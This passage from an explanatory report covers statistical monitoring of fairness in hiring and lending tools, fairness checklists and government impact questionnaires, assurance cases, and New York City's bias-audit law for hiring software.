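per pair. Since ln 20 is about 3, the alarm comes after roughly 120 pairs. With ten pairs a week, that is about three months.

Most certificates allow a tolerance. If it is 5 points, the skeptic subtracts 0.05 from each pair's difference in results before multiplying by the bet, so a pair with equal results now loses the skeptic a little money. The skeptic also splits the money to bet on both directions, and one half has to grow to 40 times its own starting stake. With a bet of 20%, detecting the same 15-point gap takes about 330 pairs, or eight months at ten pairs a week. A small employer may therefore use a seriously unfair tool for most of a year before it can detect the problem from its own data.

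The example fixes the size of the bet, but Chugg and colleagues adjust it using earlier results, never the pair being bet on. They tried the method on data about credit defaults, income and health insurance. Repeating an ordinary test without correction sometimes produced false alarms more than half the time. Betting kept false alarms within the promised rate and usually found unfair models sooner than tests corrected for repetition. It also worked when they replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through. The method isn't guaranteed to catch a gap that opens only temporarily.

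### Intervals and running totals

The betting method is good at raising alarms, but a year without one doesn't show that the gap is within the tolerance. To show that, the employer needs an interval for the gap. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of interval. A pointwise interval has a 95% chance of containing the true gap at any one moment, so over a long enough period it will almost certainly miss it at some point. A uniform interval has a 95% chance of containing the true gap at every moment. Statisticians call a series of uniform intervals a confidence sequence.

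A guarantee that holds at all times simultaneously needs a wider interval than one that holds at a single fixed time. After 1,000 decisions, Hoeffding's inequality gives a pointwise margin of 4.3 percentage points for one group's selection rate. A crude way to make the guarantee uniform is to spread the 5% chance of error over all future moments, allowing 5%/(t(t + 1)) after t decisions, which widens the margin to 9.4 points. Henzinger and colleagues use newer mathematics to get tighter intervals, and in their example of a bank that grants loans, updating the estimate took less than a millisecond per decision.

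With a confidence sequence, the employer can compare the interval with the tolerance as in a one-off test, but can do so after every decision and stop at the first clear verdict. This may take a very long time if the true gap is close to the tolerance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) used a different sequential test, and many of its audits with gaps close to the tolerance ran out of data without a verdict. Auditing true positive rates took more data than auditing selection rates, as in one-off tests.

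Factories have long used a simpler method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applies it to fairness, with a limit of 10 points on the gap in selection rates and 1 point of slack. The monitor adds up whatever exceeds 11 points and gives an alert when the total passes 10. A gap of 13 points adds 2 each time, so the alert comes at the sixth measurement. A gap of 25 points adds 14, so the alert comes at the first.

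CUSUM is good at detecting small, lasting problems that no single week would reveal. In the paper's test on 21 corrected models, it flagged nine almost immediately because the correction had never brought their gaps under the limit. It flagged another five during a simulated return of the disparity and never flagged the remaining seven. Because the return was simulated, the test doesn't show how the monitor performs in a real company.

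A CUSUM monitor also doesn't automatically limit false alarms, and random variation in small samples can easily set it off. If a tool passes 40% of both groups and 20 people from each apply every week, the measured weekly gap in pass rates will average about 12 points by chance alone. The employer should wait for larger batches or simulate a fair tool to see how often the alarm goes off.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

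Employers know selection rates immediately, but they must wait for outcomes to measure error rates. If a manager needs six months to judge a recruit, the latest true positive rate is based on people who applied at least six months ago and who may have been scored by a version of the model that no longer exists.

Outcomes can also arrive in a misleading order. A bank that makes two-year loans learns about early defaults long before it knows who will repay in full. If it counts each outcome as soon as it is known, nearly all the recent borrowers it counts will be defaulters. If one group's defaults tend to come earlier but are no more common, that group will look riskier than it is. The bank can avoid this by comparing only loans of the same age.

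Until the outcomes arrive, a deployer can watch selection rates, average scores and how often people override the system. A jump in one of these is a reason to investigate, though the applicants may simply have changed.

Some outcome data never arrives, because an employer doesn't find out how good its rejected applicants were. The original hiring tool passed 160 of group B's 200 qualified applicants and 80 of the 800 unqualified ones. If it deteriorates and passes only 120 qualified and 60 unqualified applicants, precision stays at two-thirds, so the people the employer interviews look as good as before. But the true positive rate has dropped from 80% to 60%, and the employer doesn't notice because it doesn't check the applicants it rejects, who now include 40 more qualified people.

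The fall in the selection rate from 24% to 18% may mean that the tool is rejecting more qualified people, but it could also mean that fewer qualified people applied. To find out, the employer can interview a random sample of the people the tool rejected. About 5% of them were qualified before the change, and about 10% afterwards. In a sample of 100, that would be about five qualified people before and ten after, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the employer would need several hundred interviews to be reasonably sure.

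The statistics then have to give more weight to the people sampled at random. If the employer assesses everybody who passed and one in ten of those who didn't, each assessed reject counts as ten people. Chugg and colleagues show how to include these weights in the betting method, even if the sampling rule changes over time. Very unequal weights make detection slower, and the method doesn't work at all for people who have no chance of being sampled. A bank that never lends below a certain score can't learn from its own records how applicants below that score would have repaid. Approving some of them at random would let the bank find out, but would cost it money and damage the credit scores of those who default.

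### Checking whether an update helped

Companies often report that a model's fairness gap has shrunk after an update. Ceross and Zhu examine how reliable such reports are when the auditor does almost everything right, running the old and new models on the same fresh cases with known outcomes.

Auditors usually report the size of a gap without its direction. If the true gap is zero, chance will still push the measured gap above or below zero, and its size will be positive either way. In one example, the old model has a true positive rate of 50% in both groups, and the new one has 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the update has added a gap of 5 points. With 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other, the old model's measured gap averages 2 points instead of zero, while the new model's averages close to the true 5. On average, the audit will therefore report an increase of about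 3 points instead of 5.

Averaging ten such audits makes the wrong figure look more precise but doesn't reduce the bias, because each audit has the same bias. A larger sample in each audit does reduce it.

The method used to calculate an interval also affects how often an audit reaches a conclusion and how often that conclusion is wrong. Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 simulated audits with 1,250 people in each reporting period and compared two standard methods on the same data. With the first, 78 audits reached a correct conclusion, 3 reached a wrong one, and the rest were inconclusive. With the second, 376 were correct and 43 were wrong, including 13 that falsely reported a reduction in the gap. A company that chose the second method to get more conclusions would also raise the share of its conclusions that were wrong, from about 4% to 10%.

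Even a real reduction in the gap between groups may not be an improvement. If true positive rates go from 80% and 70% to 70% for both groups, the gap has closed because the tool now misses more people in one group and does no better for the other. A useful report therefore gives each group's rates before and after the change.

These comparisons require the old model, which the provider may have retired. A deployer can prepare by saving the old model's answers to a fixed set of applications, then giving the same applications to its successor. This shows whether the two models treat those applications differently, but not how the new model would perform on a different population.

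### When to test again

The simplest rule is to repeat the test at fixed intervals. New York City, for example, requires yearly audits of hiring tools. Such a rule is easy to understand, and compliance is easy to check. But a provider can replace a model the day after its audit, and a yearly rule would let the deployer use the old result for another 364 days.

A rule based on events responds directly to the causes of expiry. It covers the events that would end the sample certificate, such as retraining or a new cutoff, and can also cover a provider's notice that it will retire a model. Facchini recommends treating such notices as a reason to repeat the audit instead of leaving them to the IT department. Deployers should also record which model version answered each request, and providers should include the version in every response.

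This rule works only if somebody notices the event. Version labels help if they change whenever the model's behavior does, but Claude Fable 5.1's results shifted in five weeks under the same label. A deployer can check for unannounced changes by sending the model the same test applications every week and comparing its answers with earlier ones. This costs little and doesn't require waiting for real applicants, but it can't detect a change in who applies.

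Monitoring real decisions can detect such a change, but it does so slowly if few people apply. The three approaches therefore complement each other, with event rules covering changes the deployer knows about, monitoring covering the rest, and a fixed date serving as a backup in case both fail.

The EU AI Act relies partly on continuous monitoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers of high-risk systems must set up post-market monitoring. The law's text, reprinted in RGPD's *Article 72*, requires them to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime to evaluate its "continuous compliance" with the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and deployers may supply some of the data. The Act's original wording, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, also requires a monitoring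 plan as part of the system's technical documentation. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a 2026 regulation gave hiring tools and other systems on the Act's main high-risk list another 16 months to comply.

These passages require providers to keep checking, but they don't set a fairness criterion, a tolerance or a false alarm rate. Two providers could both follow a monitoring plan even if one used a confidence sequence for every large group and the other only checked overall accuracy once a quarter. The authorities would have to decide whether the second plan was proportionate.

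A company that sells a hiring system built on another firm's language model must monitor the system throughout its lifetime. But as Facchini reads the Act, the model's provider does not have to give the company a set period of notice before changing the model. Until the law or a contract requires such notice, the company has to run its own weekly checks to detect changes.

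## Fairness checklists and structured arguments

Weekly checks and repeat tests happen only if someone in the company is responsible for them. A fairness checklist is a common way to assign that responsibility.

Suppose one item on the employer's checklist is to choose a fairness criterion and the largest acceptable gap. The product manager is responsible for this item and attaches evidence, such as a memo explaining why the company chose equal true positive rates and a tolerance of 2 points. The item is due at a meeting the team already holds, such as the design review, where reviewers can stop the project if they find the memo unconvincing. The dated memo also makes it harder for the team to switch to another criterion after seeing the results. Later items cover the finished model, the launch and the monitoring of real decisions.

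### A checklist designed with its users

Few early AI ethics checklists involved the people who were supposed to use them. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They conducted 14 interviews about how teams dealt with fairness problems while drafting a checklist based on existing ones. In two rounds of workshops, 38 people suggested changes and marked the items they thought would be especially easy or difficult. The researchers revised the draft after each round. In the second round, they also showed participants storyboards of how a company might use the checklist.

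The final version, Madaio's *AI Fairness Checklist*, has six stages, each with suggested moments for doing the work.

| Stage | Example of a task | Possible moment |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Consider whether the system should exist and whom it could harm | Meeting to approve the product |
| Define | Choose fairness criteria and acceptable deviations from them | Design review |
| Prototype | Test the criteria and try the system with diverse users | Go/no-go discussion |
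| Build | Repeat the tests on the production version | Release review |
| Launch | Set up ways to receive complaints and shut the system down | Final review before launch |
| Evolve | Monitor the criteria and look for unexpected groups of users | Regular product review |

A team that finds a harm it can't remove should document why, make contingency plans and "consider aborting development". This is a weak safeguard, because a team can consider stopping, decide to carry on and still complete the item.

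The researchers left numerical thresholds out of the checklist because they wanted to prompt discussion and some practitioners had worried that teams would game thresholds. A completed checklist therefore doesn't show that a system met any particular criterion, and the checklist's introduction warns that completing the items won't guarantee fairness.

Practitioners in the interviews wanted a checklist anyway, because fairness work mostly depended on committed individuals who happened to notice a problem. One participant described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel" because there was no official time to raise concerns. Others feared for their careers. Participants expected a checklist to make such objections routine and to secure time for work that teams otherwise dropped first. Accessibility was an encouraging precedent. One participant recalled that teams used to release products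 despite accessibility problems, but now held them back.

Participants also expected a checklist to fail if it conflicted with what the company rewarded. Companies judged managers by product targets that fairness work didn't help them meet. Participants thought consulting affected people and monitoring fairness after launch would be particularly difficult. Their teams often tracked revenue, speed or the number of users after launch, but not fairness, even if they had tested for it beforehand. Companies are therefore likely to neglect the work needed to keep a certificate up to date.

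These findings are mostly expectations, because Madaio and colleagues had not yet tried the checklist in real projects. They also recruited largely through professional contacts and social media, which probably attracted people who already cared about fairness. The study documents the obstacles well but provides only weak evidence that the checklist overcomes them.

In a follow-up, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organizations, three of whom had used the checklist. Adapting it to a particular product took considerable extra work. For example, one participant liked the item about who gains and loses power from a system, but expected colleagues to ask what they should do about it. Participants usually thought product or project managers should adapt the checklist, but many didn't know who should decide whether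 an item was complete. Unless someone is given that role, nobody has clear authority to stop a project over a poor answer.

### The European and Canadian questionnaires

Governments and their advisers have also written questionnaires. In 2020, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up by the European Commission, published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. Over 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, according to the Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* page. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is the equivalent for its federal departments. Both questionnaires cover privacy and other risks as well as fairness.

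| | European list | Canadian assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to use it | Nobody | Federal departments that automate decisions |
| Who answers | Preferably a mixed team of developers, lawyers, managers and frontline staff | The department, after consulting its legal and privacy staff |
| Result | Answers for the organization to discuss | A score and an impact level from I to IV |
| What follows | Whatever the organization decides | Duties that increase with the level |
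| Publication | Up to the organization | Final results, before the system goes into use |

Many of the European questions are about whether the organization has a process, such as one to test and monitor for discrimination. An employer can truthfully answer yes to that question whether it tests its hiring tool on 50 applicants or 7,000. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the criticism that the list has no assessment criterion and leaves businesses to assess themselves. *E-LENS* (2025) cites a review that found too few recommendations that companies could act on.

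A conscientious assessment can still take a lot of work. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes how eight researchers completed the list for a driver-assistance system. Two wrote a draft, two refined it with a particular focus on ethics, and the other four reviewed it from an industrial perspective. According to the list's disclaimer, there is no guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the requirements.

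Canada's version uses a department's answers to set an impact level. It contains 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce that risk, worth up to 77. Earning at least 80% of the points for these measures lowers the risk score by 15%. The impact level depends on the final score as a percentage of 169.

Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53%. This puts it at Level III, where a human has to make the final decision, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. If the department has 62 points for its safeguards, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II, where that requirement no longer applies. With 61 points, the score would stay at 90. A department near this boundary has a strong incentive to find one more safeguard to report, whether or not it protects anybody.

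Under another rule, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question is instructed to select the option with the lowest score. This is strict for questions about safeguards, since the department gets little or no credit. But for questions about risk, a department that hasn't investigated a danger scores as well as one that has investigated it and found little to worry about. Adding up all the scores can also hide a serious risk to one group if scores on other subjects are low.

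Canada's approach is strongest on publication. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the final results of their assessment before they put a system into production, and to update the assessment when the system changes. The government's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the timing of publication was unclear and that departments didn't have to release information about expert reviews. Amendments in 2023 then required them to publish both the assessment and the expert review's findings before launch. By 2024, departments had published 22 assessments, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

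### What a completed form leaves out

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines Canada's assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity. The system can automatically find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse a visa. The immigration department rated the system's overall impact as moderate (Level II) and its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

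Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer. The completed form mentions bias tests, audit trails and records of overrides, but repeatedly notes that many of these documents are not public. It gives little detail about which facts determine an application's complexity or how the sorting affects the outcome. A separate expert review by Canada's National Research Council is more informative. It describes the model as a decision tree. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept this one because it was easier to explain.

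A system that only helps people can still treat groups unequally. If it automatically confirms the eligibility of 60% of eligible applicants from one country but only 30% from another, a larger share of those from the second country have to wait for an officer to assess them. Das and colleagues also analyzed posts on Reddit, where applicants described how delays and refusals affected weddings, jobs and a parent's visit for the birth of a grandchild. These posts show that a visa decision can matter a great deal, but they don't show that the algorithm caused the delays. They come from people who chose to post, and only about 5% of the collected discussions clearly concerned visitor visas.

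Canada's newer public register of government AI systems has similar gaps. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 entries. About a quarter don't specify what data the system uses, and few explain how staff learn to interpret its output. Without such information, outsiders can hardly judge whether a system is fair.

### What surgical checklists suggest

People who promote AI checklists often point to surgery. In a 2009 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Haynes and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Before the checklist, 1.5% of 3,733 patients died in hospital after their operations, compared with 0.8% of 3,955 patients afterwards. The complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

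Ontario then encouraged its hospitals to adopt checklists by requiring each hospital to report publicly how often it used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that was not statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, the data were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range includes a worthwhile benefit but nothing close to the halving in the earlier study.

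One explanation is that hospitals ordered to use the checklist ticked the boxes without improving teamwork. In the eight hospitals, local teams introduced the checklist and trained the staff, whereas Ontario's hospitals mostly had to show that they were using one. Evidence from aviation supports this. Madaio and colleagues describe how aircraft manufacturers wrote checklists that airlines seldom adapted to their own procedures. Pilots skipped or combined items that seemed redundant, and sometimes missed critical actions.

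But the hospitals differed in other ways. Deaths fell most clearly in the poorer countries of the 2009 study. In its four hospitals in rich countries, the rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Ontario's hospitals were already fairly safe, so they had less room to improve. Neither study had a control group, and staff in the eight hospitals may have been more careful because researchers were watching. The contrast is a good reason not to expect large benefits from a mandate alone, but it doesn't prove that mandates fail.

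Another weakness of the analogy with AI is that a product team can't confirm that it has chosen the right fairness criterion in the way that a surgical team can confirm that a patient has had antibiotics, or in the way that researchers can count deaths. Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a closer match, because its checklists make sure that the right people have met to discuss risks that nobody could list in advance. There is little research on whether those checklists work.

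A regulator that orders companies to use fairness checklists should look at more than the completion rate. It could ask how often an item led a team to change or stop a project. If 200 teams complete a checklist and none changes anything, the teams are probably treating it as a formality.

### Do fairness toolkits encourage box-ticking?

Fairness toolkits are software packages that calculate measures such as the gap in true positive rates and offer methods to reduce it. They save developers work, but a developer can easily mistake the measures they include for a complete definition of fairness. The hiring tool would get a perfect result on equal error rates, and its developer might never ask what recruiters do with the scores.

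*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) cites several studies to support its point that people may misuse or ignore tools that don't fit their working habits and their employer's incentives. The practitioners who helped design the AI checklist had seen something similar in software security. One recalled colleagues who wrongly believed that completing a security checklist made them safe.

The main reply is that a tool can also prompt discussion. In the 2024 follow-up, participants said that adapting the checklist together could make colleagues more aware of possible harms and give them a common vocabulary. One team discussed early on whether its model should use race or sex, and could refer back to that discussion when the question came up again.

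In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn and colleagues (2023) had 30 machine-learning practitioners develop a model and describe their process. They found that toolkits could change people's practices for better or worse, depending partly on the person and the organization. This research relies mainly on what practitioners report, so it can't show how often toolkits lead to fairer products, but it suggests that a company should assign someone to consider the harms its toolkit doesn't measure.

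### Replacing the list with an argument

A completed checklist shows that a team took certain steps, but it usually doesn't explain why those steps make the system fair. An assurance case gives that explanation as a structured argument, with a main claim at the top, more specific claims that support it, and evidence at the bottom. Engineers have long used such arguments to justify the safety of dangerous systems. Readers can challenge the evidence, the claims, or the reasoning that connects them.

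For the hiring tool, the main claim might be that the employer's screening of warehouse applicants serves a legitimate purpose and is fair, meaning that qualified people from the two groups have chances of getting an interview that differ by at most 2 percentage points. To support this, the employer needs at least one claim at each layer. The interview figures below come from the earlier example in which recruiters treated the groups differently.

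| Layer | Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The tool passes equal shares of qualified applicants | 80% of qualified people passed in both groups in 2025 | Managers may have wrongly recorded some people as unqualified |
| Deployment | Recruiters preserve this equality | They interviewed 95% of group A's passes and 80% of group B's | The evidence contradicts the claim |
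| Policy | The score predicts work that the job requires, and applicants can correct mistakes | Performance reviews of recruits, and records of appeals | Nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have worked |

The argument fails at the deployment layer. The recruiters' choices create a 12-point gap in qualified applicants' chances of an interview, so the main claim is false even though the evidence about the model is correct. On a checklist, the employer could have truthfully ticked an item about human oversight, because recruiters do review the results.

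Suppose the employer now tells recruiters to interview everyone who passes. If the interview log shows that they do, the deployment claim holds, but the other challenges remain. The employer could address the challenge about the model by asking independent assessors to grade a sample of old applications without seeing the managers' verdicts or the applicants' groups. It could address the challenge about the policy by interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants and hiring those who seem suitable.

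The main claim also needs to state the date and population it covers. The 2025 figures can't support a 2-point tolerance for future applicants, so an honest employer would either limit the claim to 2025 or widen the tolerance and explain why.

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, and they choose which claims to include. If the employer advertises its jobs mainly where members of group A will see them, none of the evidence in the table will show it. A neat diagram may also make a weak argument look rigorous. The employer should therefore ask someone who gains nothing from the launch to look for missing claims, and an outside auditor could do the same.

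### A clinical assurance case

In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) apply this approach to a tool that predicts which patients with Type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. They divide the tool's lifecycle into design, development and deployment, and suggest claims for each phase. In the design phase, for example, meeting records could support a claim that a suitably diverse team planned the project. In the development phase, the case needs to justify the choice of data, model and measures.

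Going through the tool's history exposes several choices that need better justification. The developers reduced 476,000 records to 42,000 and used the 20 most frequently recorded variables. They filled in missing values with the average from other patients. If one group sees doctors less often, it will have more missing values, and the tool will treat more of its patients as average. A clinician helped choose the variables, which is useful evidence, but the developers chose the model types because other diabetes researchers commonly used them.

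They also evaluated the tool with accuracy and Cohen's kappa, the default measures in their software. Kappa adjusts accuracy for agreement by chance, but neither measure compares groups of patients. A tool can be 90% accurate overall while being right about 92% of the patients in a group that makes up four-fifths of the total and only 82% of the rest. These measures therefore can't support a claim that the tool doesn't discriminate.

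Kaas and colleagues also include fairness to clinicians. A hospital might expect doctors to monitor the tool without giving them extra time, or blame them when they overrule a correct prediction. The usual comparisons between groups of patients don't cover these burdens. In an assurance case, the hospital would have to state who monitors the tool and why that arrangement is fair.

The paper is a worked illustration, and Kaas and colleagues didn't measure whether the method made the tool fairer. To test whether the method helps, researchers could prepare files on several hiring systems and plant the same faults in each, such as unequal treatment by recruiters or unreliable labels. Half the reviewers would get a completed checklist and the other half an assurance case with the same evidence. The researchers could then count how many faults each group found and how often it wrongly objected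 to a sound system.

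## Bias audits required by law: New York City's experience

Companies usually decide whether an outsider reviews a checklist or an assurance case, but New York City requires outside audits of certain hiring tools. Under the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

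### Which tools the law covers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law applies to software that uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a score, ranking or recommendation, but only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

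The law applies if an employer gives the hiring tool's score a weight of 40%, and references and a work sample 30% each. If each counts for a third, the law doesn't apply, although the software is the same and a low score can still keep someone from getting the job. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, read the public comments on the last draft of the rules and found that vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions. The city kept the test of how heavily an employer relies on the tool, although civil society groups wanted it dropped because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves exempt.

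The law also doesn't cover anything that happens before someone applies. An employer needs no audit for software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. An audit would therefore miss a problem like the job advertisements that never reach mothers.

### Who audits, and with which data

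An auditor isn't independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. Almost anyone else can do the audit, because the city neither approves auditors nor keeps a list of them. The vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure it took place.

The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. The rules allow some substitutes:

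| Employer's situation | Data the audit may use |
|---|---|
| It has never used the tool | Other employers' records, or test data |
| It has used the tool, but has too few records | Records pooled with other employers', if it contributes its own, or test data |
| It has enough records | Its own records, alone or pooled, but not test data |

Pooling data across employers gives the auditor more people to count, but it can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose an employer's tool passes 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 25 of 100 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.5. The vendor's other customers have 5,000 applicants from each group, and the tool passes 50% and 48% of them. In the pooled data, the rates are 50% and 47.5%, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.95, even if the other customers are hiring for different kinds of jobs.

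Test data is any data that doesn't come from real use. The city's only requirement for it is that the summary must include where it came from and why the auditor needed it. The auditor decides how many records are too few. Auditors may not guess people's sex or ethnicity from their names, so anyone who didn't state theirs goes into an "unknown" category and isn't counted in the ratios.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

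### Working through the city's sample table

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios in three separate comparisons: between the sexes, between seven ethnic categories and between the fourteen combinations. The city's rules include a sample audit of 2,571 applicants, in which men and women look almost identical, with a ratio of 0.979 for women. Some of the combinations look different:

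| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 0.997 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.981 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.877 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | **0.789** |

Native American women are the only combination below 0.8, but with 17 applicants this means little.

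The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which here means fewer than 52 people. Three of the fourteen combinations are that small, including Native American women. An auditor who used this option would publish a table with no ratio below 0.8. The summary would still have to justify each omission and give the group's size and selection rate.

The sample also contains a mistake. The table for ethnicity alone lists 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants as selected, a ratio of 0.97, but the rows for Hispanic men and women add up to 172 of 395, a ratio of 0.84. The figures are only illustrative, but the mistake shows how easily such a table can go wrong and how readers can catch errors when the table includes the counts.

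Many tools give a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 500 people from each group apply, and 260 from group A and 240 from group B score above the median. The rates are 52% and 48%, so the ratio is 0.92, and the employer would publish only that ratio. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are from group A, the actual selection rates are 14% and 6%, a ratio of 0.43.

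An earlier draft of the rules compared average scores. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither this measure nor the one that replaced it can reliably detect bias, because both miss differences elsewhere in the distribution of scores. They work for Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits and would have to run the test they criticize.

The employer must post the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each category, the rates and ratios, the number of people whose category is unknown, and the date it began using the tool. This information must stay online until at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice, but doesn't have to offer them another way to apply.

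### No pass mark

Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio. It allows an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 to publish the result and keep using the tool. The city says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and the published figures could help someone sue under them.

The four-fifths rule influences the audits even though Local Law 144 never mentions it. California officials developed the rule in the early 1970s, reportedly as a compromise between advisers who wanted a 70% threshold and others who wanted 90%. Federal agencies adopted it in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection to help them decide which employers to look at more closely. Groves and colleagues describe it as an arbitrary bureaucratic compromise, but most of the auditors they interviewed had to address it because clients cared about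 it.

An employer can lose a discrimination case even if the ratio is above 0.8. Under the federal guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and practically. Suppose a large employer has 10,000 applicants from each of two groups and selects 50% of one and 42% of the other. The ratio is 0.84, but the gap of 8 percentage points has a margin of error of only about 1.4 points, and 800 more people from the second group would have been selected at the first group's rate.

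A good ratio for the whole process may not protect an employer from a discrimination claim either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a state agency's written test. The agency then promoted 23% of the black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this overall result was no defense against a claim that the test discriminated.

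The audits also cover only sex and ethnicity. Wright and colleagues note that the federal employment regulator's first settlement over algorithmic hiring, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. Such software could have a ratio of 1.00 for every group in a New York audit.

The federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement lowers one of the risks of publishing a bad audit. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), federal officials argued in a June memo that such enforcement contradicts the main employment discrimination statute.

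### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and contacting the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

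The study can't show how many of the 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. Some may not use such a tool at all, or may have decided that they don't rely on it heavily enough for the law to apply. Others may have posted an audit where the students didn't find it, or had one done and kept it private, which would be a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

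Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. The tools may have been mostly fine by this measure, but some evidence suggests that employers withheld bad results. Auditors told the researchers that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. One employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 and didn't reply when the researchers asked why.

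Withholding a bad audit can be rational. The fine is $500 to $1,500 a day, so a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and only if it is detected. A discrimination lawsuit based on the published figures could cost much more.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on the subject, but the team published its data and code.

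In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Much of the difference between this figure and nine in 386 comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios, three of which equal 1 because they belong to the top groups. If each of the other 20 had a 3% chance of falling below 0.8, and the chances were independent, 46% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some of these low ratios would arise by chance in small groups, like the 17 women in the city's sample. None of the low ratios in the actual audits came from comparing men with women overall.

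The missing data is more worrying. In 83% of the audits, some applicants hadn't stated their sex or ethnicity, and in several, these people far outnumbered those who had. In the city's sample, the tool selected 170 of 390 black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84, but the ethnicity of another 250 applicants was unknown. If all 250 were black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all and 1.27 if it had selected them all.

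Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the people whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to the same one. When they assumed that these people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%, which is still far higher than the reports show.

Readers could learn nothing about the audited tools from some of the test data. In one audit, a random number generator, which favors no group, produced the applicants' scores. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Only 16% of the reports used test data, while 75% used historical data.

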